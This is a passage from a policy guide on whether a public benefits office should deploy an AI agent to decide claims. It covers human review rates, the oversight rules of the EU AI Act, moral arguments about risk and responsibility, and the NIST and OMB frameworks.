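The last two rows of the table show what could happen after a silent update. If the agent's errors doubled and reviewers still caught the same share, 36.8 errors a day would remain, almost as many as the agent used to make before review. Detection could also fall, because reviewers might not have learned to look for the new kinds of errors. In that case, 58.4 would remain. Reviewers would still be correcting 21.6 errors a day, the same number as before the update, so a manager who tracked only corrections would not notice the increase in errors.

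The office can get more from the same number of reviewers by choosing carefully which cases they check. If it could identify a quarter of decisions that contained half of all the errors, four reviewers would correct 10.8 errors a day instead of 5.4. How well this works depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. On 1,000 cases a day at six minutes each, that difference would add up to almost ten hours of review a day.

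But if people review only the cases that look risky, nobody will find errors in the others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, with AI flagging possible payment errors and people correcting them. When the assumed success rate for human correction fell from 80% to 60%, 17 jurisdictions met the error target if they reviewed only flagged cases, and 24 met it if they also did ordinary review. When the AI's assumed detection rate fell by the same amount, the numbers were 17 and 25. Adding ordinary review helped because it could find errors that the AI had not flagged. The benefits office could likewise spend most of its review time on high-risk cases and keep some for a random sample.

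Sampling also treats people unequally, as the EDPS points out. A claimant outside the sample gets no review. If the agent makes more mistakes about a small group, such as refugees with foreign documents, a random sample may include too few of their cases to reveal the problem. The office can review a larger share of that group's cases.

The measure counts all corrections equally, even those made after the payment run. The office should therefore separately count the corrections it makes within the time to harm. It should also count wrongly stopped payments separately from overpayments, because a stopped payment can do more damage.

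### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more than appointing a reviewer. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

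The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
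- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The AI Act's *Recital 73* adds that overseers should have the competence, training and authority to do the job. It also calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override. Human oversight under the Act is therefore meant to work alongside technical control. For systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm each identification separately before the deployer acts on it.

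An overseer with all five abilities still cannot make the provider restore last month's version of a model.

### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with questions such as whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override them correctly. A checklist takes little effort, but an auditor using one may approve oversight that does not work. Observing overseers produces better evidence, but it needs specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to a later version of the system.

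The trial with doctors in Pakistan shows how a checklist can mislead. All 44 had completed AI training, so an auditor could have ticked that box for every one of them, yet wrong suggestions still reduced their scores. For the benefits office, the two approaches might look like this:

| Ability | What a checklist would accept | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and spot faults | A training certificate | Whether reviewers can pick out the kinds of case that the agent often gets wrong |
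| Remain aware of automation bias | A signed statement that the reviewer has read about it | How the same cases turn out with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice |
| Interpret the output | A user manual | Whether reviewers can explain what a draft decision is based on |
| Override the output | A "reject" button and written permission | How many wrong decisions reviewers overturn during ordinary work |
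| Stop the system | A stop button | How quickly the staff on duty halt the agent in an unannounced drill |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could present almost any arrangement as compliant, especially if it chooses its justification afterwards. The office should therefore decide in advance what detection rate it needs, as with the stop drills.

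How often reviewers agree with the system is a poor measure of whether they are useful. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The officers might have been careless, or the recommendations might have been good. At the benefits office, a reviewer who approved every decision without reading it would be right 96% of the time. To find out whether reviewers are useful, the office has to measure what they do when the agent is wrong.

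The office can test its reviewers by adding decisions it knows are wrong to the ordinary queue. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners straight away whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends such exercises because they keep people alert as well as measuring their performance. The office would have to mark the planted decisions in a part of the system that reviewers cannot see, and remove them before the payment run.

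A small test can fail to show whether the agent with human review would leave fewer errors than the 20 a day the office's caseworkers make now. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. With full coverage and 90% remediation, between 15 and 22 of the agent's errors would then remain each day, which could be better or worse than the caseworkers' 20. If the observed rate stayed at 60%, the office would need about 470 planted errors to tell, which would take 47 working days at ten a day.

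Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes this point about a test in which AI models reviewed drafts with planted errors. The reviewers caught 89% of one kind, which left a telltale duplicate in the draft, but only 44–67% of the others. These results don't show how well people would do, but anyone who plants errors has the same difficulty choosing them. The benefits office could reuse mistakes that the agent made in its trials, in the same proportions, and include omissions as well as wrong figures. It should also count how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

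If reviewers detect too few errors, the office can change the review process and test it again. Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the agent's, so the agent's answer is less likely to influence them. Two people could assess the most serious cases independently. The EDPS describes both methods and reports research in which people who encountered system failures during training showed less automation bias. All three measures take more staff time, so the office would have to recalculate how many reviewers it needs.

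Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify an algorithm and show that empirical evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification through a democratic process. This would be slow, but it would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on claimants who have already lost money.

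### The moral crumple zone

Weak oversight can harm the reviewer as well as the claimant. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator could barely control. The operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

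Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After a fault in the water system, the reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

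Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they made wrong decisions because they had wrong information. Other people had designed the control room, and managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began. The newspapers' focus on the operators drew attention away from these earlier decisions.

Her more recent example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and Elish notes that prosecutors might charge the driver with manslaughter. According to the EDPS, the driver had been watching a television show on her phone. But American safety investigators also found that Uber's system had not done enough to make sure she was paying attention. Even if she was at fault, Uber could share the blame, because a company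 that asks someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should expect their attention to wander.

At the benefits office, each of the 15 reviewers would check about 67 cases a day and see fewer than three errors. Suppose an unannounced update by the provider makes the agent overlook a new type of disability certificate, and a reviewer approves a decision that stops a disabled man's payment. The log records her name and the time of her approval, but not the update, the certificate's absence from her screen or the six minutes her manager allowed for each case. An investigator who read only the log would conclude that she had made the mistake.

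The EDPS recommends examining the whole arrangement for causes before blaming an individual. To make that possible, the office could record the evidence shown on the reviewer's screen and the number of cases in her queue, along with the model version. It should also let reviewers refuse to sign a decision they have not had time to check.

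## Weighing the moral reasons for and against declining

Suppose the benefits office's tests give mixed results. The purpose is acceptable, the pause button works, and the agent would take minutes to decide cases that now wait two weeks. But the provider can change or withdraw the model, reviewers miss four in ten of the agent's errors, and the remaining caseworkers could handle only 250 cases a day without the agent. Whether the office may expose claimants to these risks is a moral question that more testing cannot settle.

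### Imposing risk on people who have not accepted it

One argument for declining starts from the position of the claimants:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk they have not accepted, unless they share in the benefit.
2. The agent would expose claimants to the risk of losing a payment by mistake.
3. Claimants have not accepted this risk, and the savings go to the office.
4. Therefore the office should not deploy the agent.

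The first premise draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), which starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. Risk analysts more often add up all the risks of a project and compare them with all the benefits. Hansson's lecture slides, published by KTH, a university in Stockholm, list this method among the "myths" of risk.

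Totals don't show who bears the risk. Suppose the agent cuts wrong decisions from 20 a day to 18, but wrong decisions about refugees with foreign documents rise from one a day to five. Those refugees are now five times as likely to suffer a mistake, even though the total has fallen.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes a method for finding such problems. The analyst identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides. One person can have several roles, and the analyst looks for combinations that are ethically troubling. At the benefits office, managers decide and benefit but face no risk, while claimants face the risk and have no say. Claimants get nothing in return if the agent only saves the office money on salaries, but if it also pays them two weeks sooner, they benefit too, and the third premise is partly false.

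Critics reply that a right against risk would forbid almost everything people do. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of driving. Most people think it is wrong to drive in a way that creates a one-in-ten chance of hitting a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is one in a billion. Standard moral theories do not easily explain at what probability the risk becomes wrong to impose.

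*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two replies to the paralysis objection. Defenders of the right could say that only risks above some threshold violate it, or that people may impose risks if they pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both replies and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

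Hansson avoids needing an exact threshold by letting other considerations override the right. He suggests that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, a pedestrian puts up with other people's driving because she also takes buses and receives deliveries. People will disagree about what counts as fair, but the office can still take steps to meet the test. It could check that the agent does not raise the risk for any identifiable group, compensate claimants for losses caused by its mistakes, and let anyone ask for a caseworker instead.

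These measures matter more than a consent form would. People who need the money for rent cannot afford to refuse, so their signatures would be weak evidence that they accept the risk.

### Taking on duties the organisation cannot carry out

A different argument concerns what the office would be promising:

1. By deploying the agent, the office commits itself to correcting the agent's errors in time and to paying people if the model becomes unavailable.
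2. An organisation should not take on duties that it knows it cannot carry out.
3. The tests show that the office could not carry out these duties.
4. Therefore the office should not deploy the agent.

The second premise is familiar from ordinary life. A childminder who accepts six children, knowing that she can watch only four, wrongs the parents even if nobody gets hurt, because they relied on her and stopped looking for anyone else. Claimants have even less chance to make other arrangements, since they cannot take their claims to another office.

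But the office already has a duty to decide claims correctly and on time, and it fails 20 people a day. Declining to deploy the agent avoids making new promises, but it does not release the office from that duty, which it may continue to breach.

The two failures differ in that the office could reduce its caseworkers' errors by hiring and training more of them, but could not restore a model that the provider has withdrawn. This reply holds only if the office has the budget to hire. If ministers have frozen recruitment for years, the office has to choose between two ways of failing claimants, and the argument from duties doesn't determine which it should choose.

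The office can often reduce the new duty to one it can carry out. If the agent decided only 250 cases a day and caseworkers kept the other 750, withdrawing the agent for 12 working days would leave a backlog of 3,000 cases instead of 9,000. The office would save less money, but it would be more likely to keep its promise.

### The responsibility gap

A claimant who loses a payment because of a mistake may want both the money and someone to hold responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that when a machine learns as it works, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible.

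Responsibility for an ordinary machine follows control. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that does not fit this arrangement. It records which kinds of ground were easy to cross, steers by those records and falls into a hole. The operator did not send it there. The programmer wrote correct software, and the vehicle collected the records only after it had landed.

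The argument for declining adds a moral premise to this account:

1. When a system harms someone, there should be somebody who can fairly answer for the harm.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they were able to control.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning system has enough control over what it does in a particular case.
4. Therefore nobody could fairly answer for some of the harm, and the organisation should not deploy the system.

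Matthias accepts that the gap exists but thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simpler software. He wants moral practice and the law to change instead.

The argument also leaves out the decision whether to use the system, which the organisation controls completely. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog off its lead is responsible if it bites, even though he did not control the dog at that moment. Matthias similarly allows that the manufacturer of a lift that learns from its passengers' habits might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings, even if nobody could have predicted a particular fault.

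A defender of the argument can answer that being responsible for the launch doesn't make the office responsible for the agent's mistake. The office could explain why it thought the agent was worth the risk and still be unable to tell a claimant why the agent misjudged her case. How much this matters depends on what can still be done for her. A caseworker can decide her case again and give reasons. The office can also compensate her without finding anyone at fault, much as societies use insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents. Neither remedy helps someone who has died, so this gap in responsibility is a much stronger reason to decline deployment when a system's mistakes can kill.

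Some apparent responsibility gaps are failures of record-keeping. Matthias describes machines that change through their own experience, but when an unannounced update changes a hosted model, somebody controlled that change, and good records can show who.

### The costs of not deploying

The comparison so far has been biased against deploying the agent, because it leaves out the people harmed by declining. They are harder to identify than the people a system harms, since nobody can point to the claimant who would have received her money on time if the agent had been deployed.

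For *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun and colleagues asked nearly 300 people from varied backgrounds to suggest uses for AI and to consider the harms and benefits of both developing and not developing them. According to Chappidi and Singh's *To Build or Not to Build* (2026), participants were wary of technosolutionism, the habit of treating technology as the answer to every problem, but they also feared losing the benefits of certain uses if nobody developed them. The uses they suggested contrasted sharply with the industry's emphasis on work and business productivity.

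The participants were imagining systems, so the survey cannot show whether claimants would accept an agent that decides their payments. It does suggest that an organisation should ask the people affected what they would lose if it declined, as well as what they fear if it goes ahead. Chappidi and Singh similarly argue that abandoning a system can prevent a broken or unethical one from reaching anyone, but can also deprive people of a well-designed one that ran into practical difficulties.

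The loss from declining is greatest where the alternative is no service at all. Matthias describes software that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, intended for places that have no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Requiring an expert to confirm every result would defeat the software's purpose, because a clinic with an expert wouldn't need it. If a clinic in such an area declined the software because no expert could supervise it, patients might get no diagnosis.

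#### Waymo's crash figures

Driverless cars provide the best evidence that refusing to deploy an AI system may lead to preventable deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. That is 0.67 such crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or 841 fewer in total. There were 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, a difference of 55 crashes. This figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show how many lives the cars saved.

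Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and uses methods that have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The human figures are less certain because many crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo assumed that 32% go unreported and raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

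The result is limited in other ways. The human figures exclude freeways. They also cover all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so they do not show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. These limits do not remove the difference on the streets where the cars already drive.

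The figures also bear on the objection that pedestrians never consented to share the road with driverless cars, which many of them will never ride in. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. If those figures are right, most people exposed to the new risk are safer than before. But some may still suffer a crash that a human driver would have avoided, and the lower average risk doesn't make up for the harm to them.

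#### The errors of the existing process

The benefits office has a weaker case for deployment than Waymo. Even with every decision reviewed, the agent would leave at best 1.6 fewer errors a day than the caseworkers do now, or about 400 fewer over a year of 250 working days, so its main benefit is speed. If a better agent left only five errors a day after review, compared with the caseworkers' 20, declining to deploy it would mean about 3,750 more wrong decisions a year.

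Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, the office should worry more about a claimant whose payment the agent wrongly stops than about one who is paid late because the office declined to deploy the agent. The distinction is less useful to a public office than to a passer-by, because the office is responsible for paying both claimants.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

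Declining for now can be justified even when declining for good cannot:

1. If an organisation can undo one choice but not another, and it expects to learn more, it has a reason to make the choice that it can undo.
2. The office can end a delay whenever it likes, but it cannot undo the harm when someone loses their home after a wrongly stopped payment.
3. The office would learn more about the agent by waiting.
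4. Therefore the office has a reason to wait.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Someone whose payment is two weeks late may lose their home, and the office cannot later make up for the months in which a good system would have helped people. The office also learns nothing just by waiting. Waymo, for example, could publish its figures only because its cars had already driven millions of miles.

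Whether waiting is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely a fault is and how much good or harm the agent would do. The numbers in this example are invented. The office thinks there is an 80% chance its agent is sound and a 20% chance it has a hidden fault. Over two years, a sound agent would prevent 100 evictions by getting money to people sooner. A faulty agent would cause 200 before the office discovered the fault and stopped the agent.

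The office can launch now, or it can first spend six months testing the agent on copies of live cases. The test would reveal any fault, but the delay would lose a quarter of the benefit, leaving 75 prevented evictions if the agent is sound. The expected number of evictions prevented, after subtracting those caused, is:

- launch now: (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 200) = 40;
- wait and test: (0.8 × 75) + (0.2 × 0) = 60.

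Waiting is better by 20 evictions. The delay costs 0.8 × 25 = 20, but it avoids 0.2 × 200 = 40. The answer can change if any of the assumptions does:

| Assumption | Launch now | Wait and test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 60 | Wait |
| The office would stop a faulty agent after 50 evictions instead of 200 | 70 | 60 | Launch |
| The chance of a fault is 5% instead of 20% | 85 | About 71 | Launch |
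| The test would catch only a quarter of faults | 40 | 30 | Launch |

The second row shows that control matters to this decision because an organisation that can find and stop a fault quickly has less to gain from waiting than one that depends on a slow provider. The last row shows the risk of delaying without a plan. In this example, a test has to catch at least half of all faults to be worth a six-month wait, and if the office postponed the launch without testing anything, the expected result would fall to 20.

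A small pilot is sometimes better than either choice. Suppose the office lets the agent decide 5% of live cases for six months, and this is enough to reveal a fault. A faulty agent would then cause about ten evictions instead of 200, and the expected result would be 59, almost as good as the perfect test on copies. If the fault appeared only with real claimants, the test on copies would miss it and the pilot would be far better, although it would put some of those claimants at risk.

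The calculation treats an eviction that the office causes as just as bad as one it fails to prevent. If the office gave double weight to the evictions it caused, launching now would score zero in the first row, and the two choices would tie at 60 in the second. Hansson's objection to totals applies here too. If the agent's hidden fault affected only disabled claimants, they would bear all the risk while others got most of the benefit, and the total number of evictions would not show this.

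### "Someone else will do it"

People who have doubts about a project often go ahead because refusing seems pointless. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family, which includes small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will continue whether or not George joins, and that if he refuses, the post will go to someone with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

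A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubts that this is so obviously right. The utilitarian argument leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do. To accept it, George would also have to treat his opposition to the weapons as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary. Williams thinks that someone who regards his moral feelings this way loses his integrity in the most literal sense, because those feelings are part of who he is.

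The English philosopher Jonathan Glover replied in a 1975 essay, cited here in its authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He considers a scientist in much the same position and points out that the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway would also cover a hired killer, since somebody else is always willing to take that job. Yet Glover thinks the excuse is hard to refute for anyone who cares mainly about results.

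He thinks asking "What if everyone did that?" does not help, because a full description of the scientist's act has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the post. If everyone in that position accepted, the outcome would be the same as if they had all refused and others had taken their places.

Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may make the research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life.

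These considerations usually favour refusing, but Glover admits that they do not always do so. They are weakest for a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects, and George nearly fits that description. Williams also doubts that George would set an example by refusing, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably already made up their minds.

If the side effects favour accepting, Glover thinks that a person who refuses anyway may be putting his own clean hands before other people's welfare. He also rejects the claim that setting a moral feeling aside destroys a person's integrity. Someone may recoil from experiments on animals, then consider the medical benefits and decide that the reaction was excessive, without losing their identity. Glover adds that people can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the refusal was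 a mistake.

Williams has the better of the argument on one point. A person's responsibility for an act does not disappear because a substitute is available, just as an accomplice remains an accomplice when others would have helped. But Glover is right that someone who refuses in order to prevent harm should check whether refusing would prevent any. One refusal can change the outcome in several ways:

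- The substitute may be slower, less skilled or more expensive. If there is a 90% chance that another contractor would build a harmful system, refusing still removes a tenth of the expected harm, and the search for a substitute delays the rest.
- The refusal may cross what Glover calls an absolute threshold, a sharp boundary between two outcomes. If a project needs three specialists and only three exist, any one of them can stop it.
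- The harm may come in degrees, so that each contribution makes it slightly worse.
- Other people may follow. Glover calls this a spiral, in which each refusal makes the next more likely. It depends on people knowing about the refusal and respecting whoever made it.

A small contribution to a harm is easy to dismiss because its effect may be too small to notice. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, calls his answer to this problem the Principle of Divisibility. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet all 100 villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a supplier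 whose software performs one small step in an unjust system cannot treat its share of the harm as zero.

A refusal can also make things worse if the substitute is more zealous or less careful, as might happen in George's case. AI developers make this argument about their competitors. Anyone who relies on it should be able to name the likely substitute and explain what that substitute would do differently, because the argument is convenient for people who wanted to accept anyway.

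The company that supplies the benefits agent could reasonably argue that, if it withdrew, the office would buy a similar system elsewhere. The office cannot make the same argument, because no other organisation decides its claims. If it declines to deploy the agent, its claimants will avoid the agent's errors but will not get faster decisions.

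## Turning the assessment into a recorded decision

The benefits office now has its test results and the moral arguments on both sides, and somebody has to decide. The office can deploy the agent as planned, deploy it for a narrower task, postpone the launch until a named condition is met, or decline to deploy it.

| Decision | When it fits | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The system meets every criterion for the planned task | The remaining risks, who accepts them and the date of the next review |
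| Deploy for a narrower task | The system fails a criterion that matters less for a smaller task | The permitted task, the excluded tasks and how the office will keep the use from spreading |
| Postpone | The office can name what is missing and expects to obtain it | The condition, who is working on it and the date when the proposal lapses |
| Decline | The purpose is unacceptable, or the office has no realistic way to meet a criterion | The reason, and which new facts would justify another look |

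A decision to postpone needs a condition the office can test, such as "postponed until caseworkers can decide 1,000 cases in a day without the agent." If the condition is "until the technology matures," people will disagree about when it has been met.

Narrowing the task helps only if the smaller task depends less on the missing control. If the office restricted the agent to housing benefit, fewer people would be at risk, but the provider could still change the model without telling anyone.

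### Who decides and who can veto

The person who decides should be answerable for the results and able to pay for the controls. US government guidance differs on how senior that person should be. NIST (2023), in its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, wants an organisation's executives to take responsibility for decisions about deployment risks. In a 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to let trained officials accept risks "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the outcome of the work.

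At the benefits office, the head of benefits should decide, because she is close enough to the claims to understand an error and senior enough to keep caseworkers on the payroll. The project manager and the vendor should supply evidence but not decide, because both gain if the agent launches.

Someone outside the project should check the evidence first. OMB requires an independent review of the riskier uses before an official accepts the risk. NIST recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, and consulting a broad set of interested parties. For the office, these parties would include caseworkers and groups that represent claimants.

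A veto is useful when a majority should not be able to outvote an objection. The office's lawyer could have a veto over unlawful purposes, and the head of payments could have one over any launch without a working fallback. Each veto should cover one subject, and whoever uses it should write down the reason and what would remove the objection. Otherwise a manager could use a veto over payments to block a project he dislikes for other reasons.

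### Fixing the criteria before the results

The office should write down its criteria before it sees any results. Manheim and Homewood suggest choosing the measures and review dates while planning the system. They also suggest a pre-mortem, in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works out why.

Suppose the office decided to launch only if 15 or fewer errors a day remained after review. The expected figure of 18.4 would be too high. But if the office had set no limit, a manager could call 18.4 a success because it is lower than the caseworkers' 20, and an opponent could just as easily say that anything above 10 is unacceptable.

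The danger grows with the number of measures. If the office compares the agent with its caseworkers on ten independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can then choose one that improved only by luck.

When there is a good reason to change a criterion, such as a new eligibility rule, the office should record the old limit, the new limit and the reason, and run the test again on fresh cases.

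Its criteria and results might look like this:

| Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 20 errors a day remain after review, even at the cautious end of the estimate | 18.4 expected, but anything from 15 to 22 is plausible after 100 planted errors | Unresolved |
| The stop fails no more than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence | No failures in 300 drills | Yes |
| The weekly test has at least a 90% chance of revealing a doubled error rate | About 96% | Yes |
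| Caseworkers can decide 1,000 cases on the next working day without the agent | 250 cases | No |

The office should require all four. A reliable stop cannot compensate for a shortage of caseworkers, because halting the agent would leave cases undecided.

### What the main frameworks require

#### The NIST framework

NIST's framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and an organisation can halt a project in the last three. After mapping the system's purpose, setting and likely effects, it should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. After measuring the risks, it can remove the system from development or use. In Manage, it determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed. NIST's companion guidance adds that AI may not be the right solution to a problem, and recommends considering non-automated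 methods.

In its framework, NIST asks each organisation to set and document its own limit on risk, and to show that the remaining risk is within that limit. Two organisations with different limits could therefore follow the framework, get identical test results and reach opposite decisions.

NIST describes its *AI Risk Management Framework* as voluntary on the framework's overview page. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

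#### US federal rules on high-impact AI

OMB's memo binds federal agencies, though its rules on high-impact AI exempt the intelligence agencies. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The consultancy ML Strategies (2025) lists decisions about access to housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes as examples. If the benefits office were a federal agency, its agent would almost certainly count as high-impact.

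The memo requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, including tests before deployment. It gave them 365 days from April 2025 to document that they had done so. An agency must safely discontinue a system that does not comply, and must stop using one whose risks it cannot properly reduce.

These duties depend on how an agency classifies the system. An agency can argue that a system is not high-impact because its output is only a minor part of the decision, but adding a human reviewer is not enough by itself. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, said AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. OMB presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact. An official who thinks one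 of them does not meet the definition must say so in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

#### Articles 26 and 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

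Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private companies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The benefits office would have to describe:

- how it will use the agent, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the agent is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how people will oversee the agent;
- what the office will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

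The office then reports the results to the authority that supervises the market for AI systems. Article 27 does not set a level of risk at which the office has to decline to deploy the system, so an office could describe a serious risk, submit the assessment and deploy anyway, unless another rule prevented it.

From 2 December 2027, both articles apply to uses such as benefit decisions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act also has transitional rules for systems already in use, so an office that launches a system before December 2027 should check which duties will apply to it and when.

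#### Tools for public agencies

Some tools help agencies decide whether to build a system at all. Anna Kawakami and colleagues developed the *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) with American public agencies and community groups. Its questions, which staff discuss at the start of a project, cover the proposal's goals, its social and legal effects, the limits of the data and the model, and the agency's ability to govern the system. This discussion might show the benefits office that claimants spend most of their two-week wait gathering documents, so an agent that decides cases in minutes would save them little time.

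Other tools are written as if the project will go ahead. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI and data science ethics framework* includes a questionnaire for the deployment phase, made up of yes-or-no questions whose answers teams must support with evidence. The questions cover several of the right subjects, including who monitors the system, what happens when an indicator crosses a pre-defined threshold, and whether the team could take the model offline and use a fallback. But none of the questions is about whether to deploy, and the booklet does not explain what should happen if a team answers no.

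| Framework | Is it binding? | When must an organisation stop? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework, version 1.0 | No | Never, though it can halt the project at three points |
| OMB's memo | Yes, for federal agencies | When a high-impact system lacks the minimum safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | When it has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Never, though it must assess the effects and report them |
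| *Situate AI Guidebook* | No | Never, though staff discuss whether to proceed |
| Ministry of Justice questionnaire | It is an internal tool, not a law | The booklet sets no rule |

### The documentation form and the maturity model

Supervision cannot always work, so Manheim and Homewood put the burden of proof on the developer or deployer, who has to explain why its methods are sufficient for the risks. They also want organisations to publish their documentation or have outsiders review it. Otherwise, they argue, nobody can distinguish a real safeguard from "safety-washing", which gives an appearance of safety without reducing the risk.

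Some systems don't need elaborate supervision. Manheim and Homewood suggest that a text adventure game may need no supervision of its own, because the models behind it already have safeguards. But they want developers to justify such a claim, since it is easy to call a product harmless without thinking about its effects.

Their form has seven fields. An organisation fills it in for each method of supervision, so the benefits office would need several. Two of them might look like this:

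| Field | Reviewing every decision | Returning the work to caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Approval before a decision takes effect | Fallback to manual decisions |
| Timing and type | During operation; human control | During operation; human control |
| Risks it reduces | Wrong decisions by the agent | A silent update that makes the agent worse; loss of the model |
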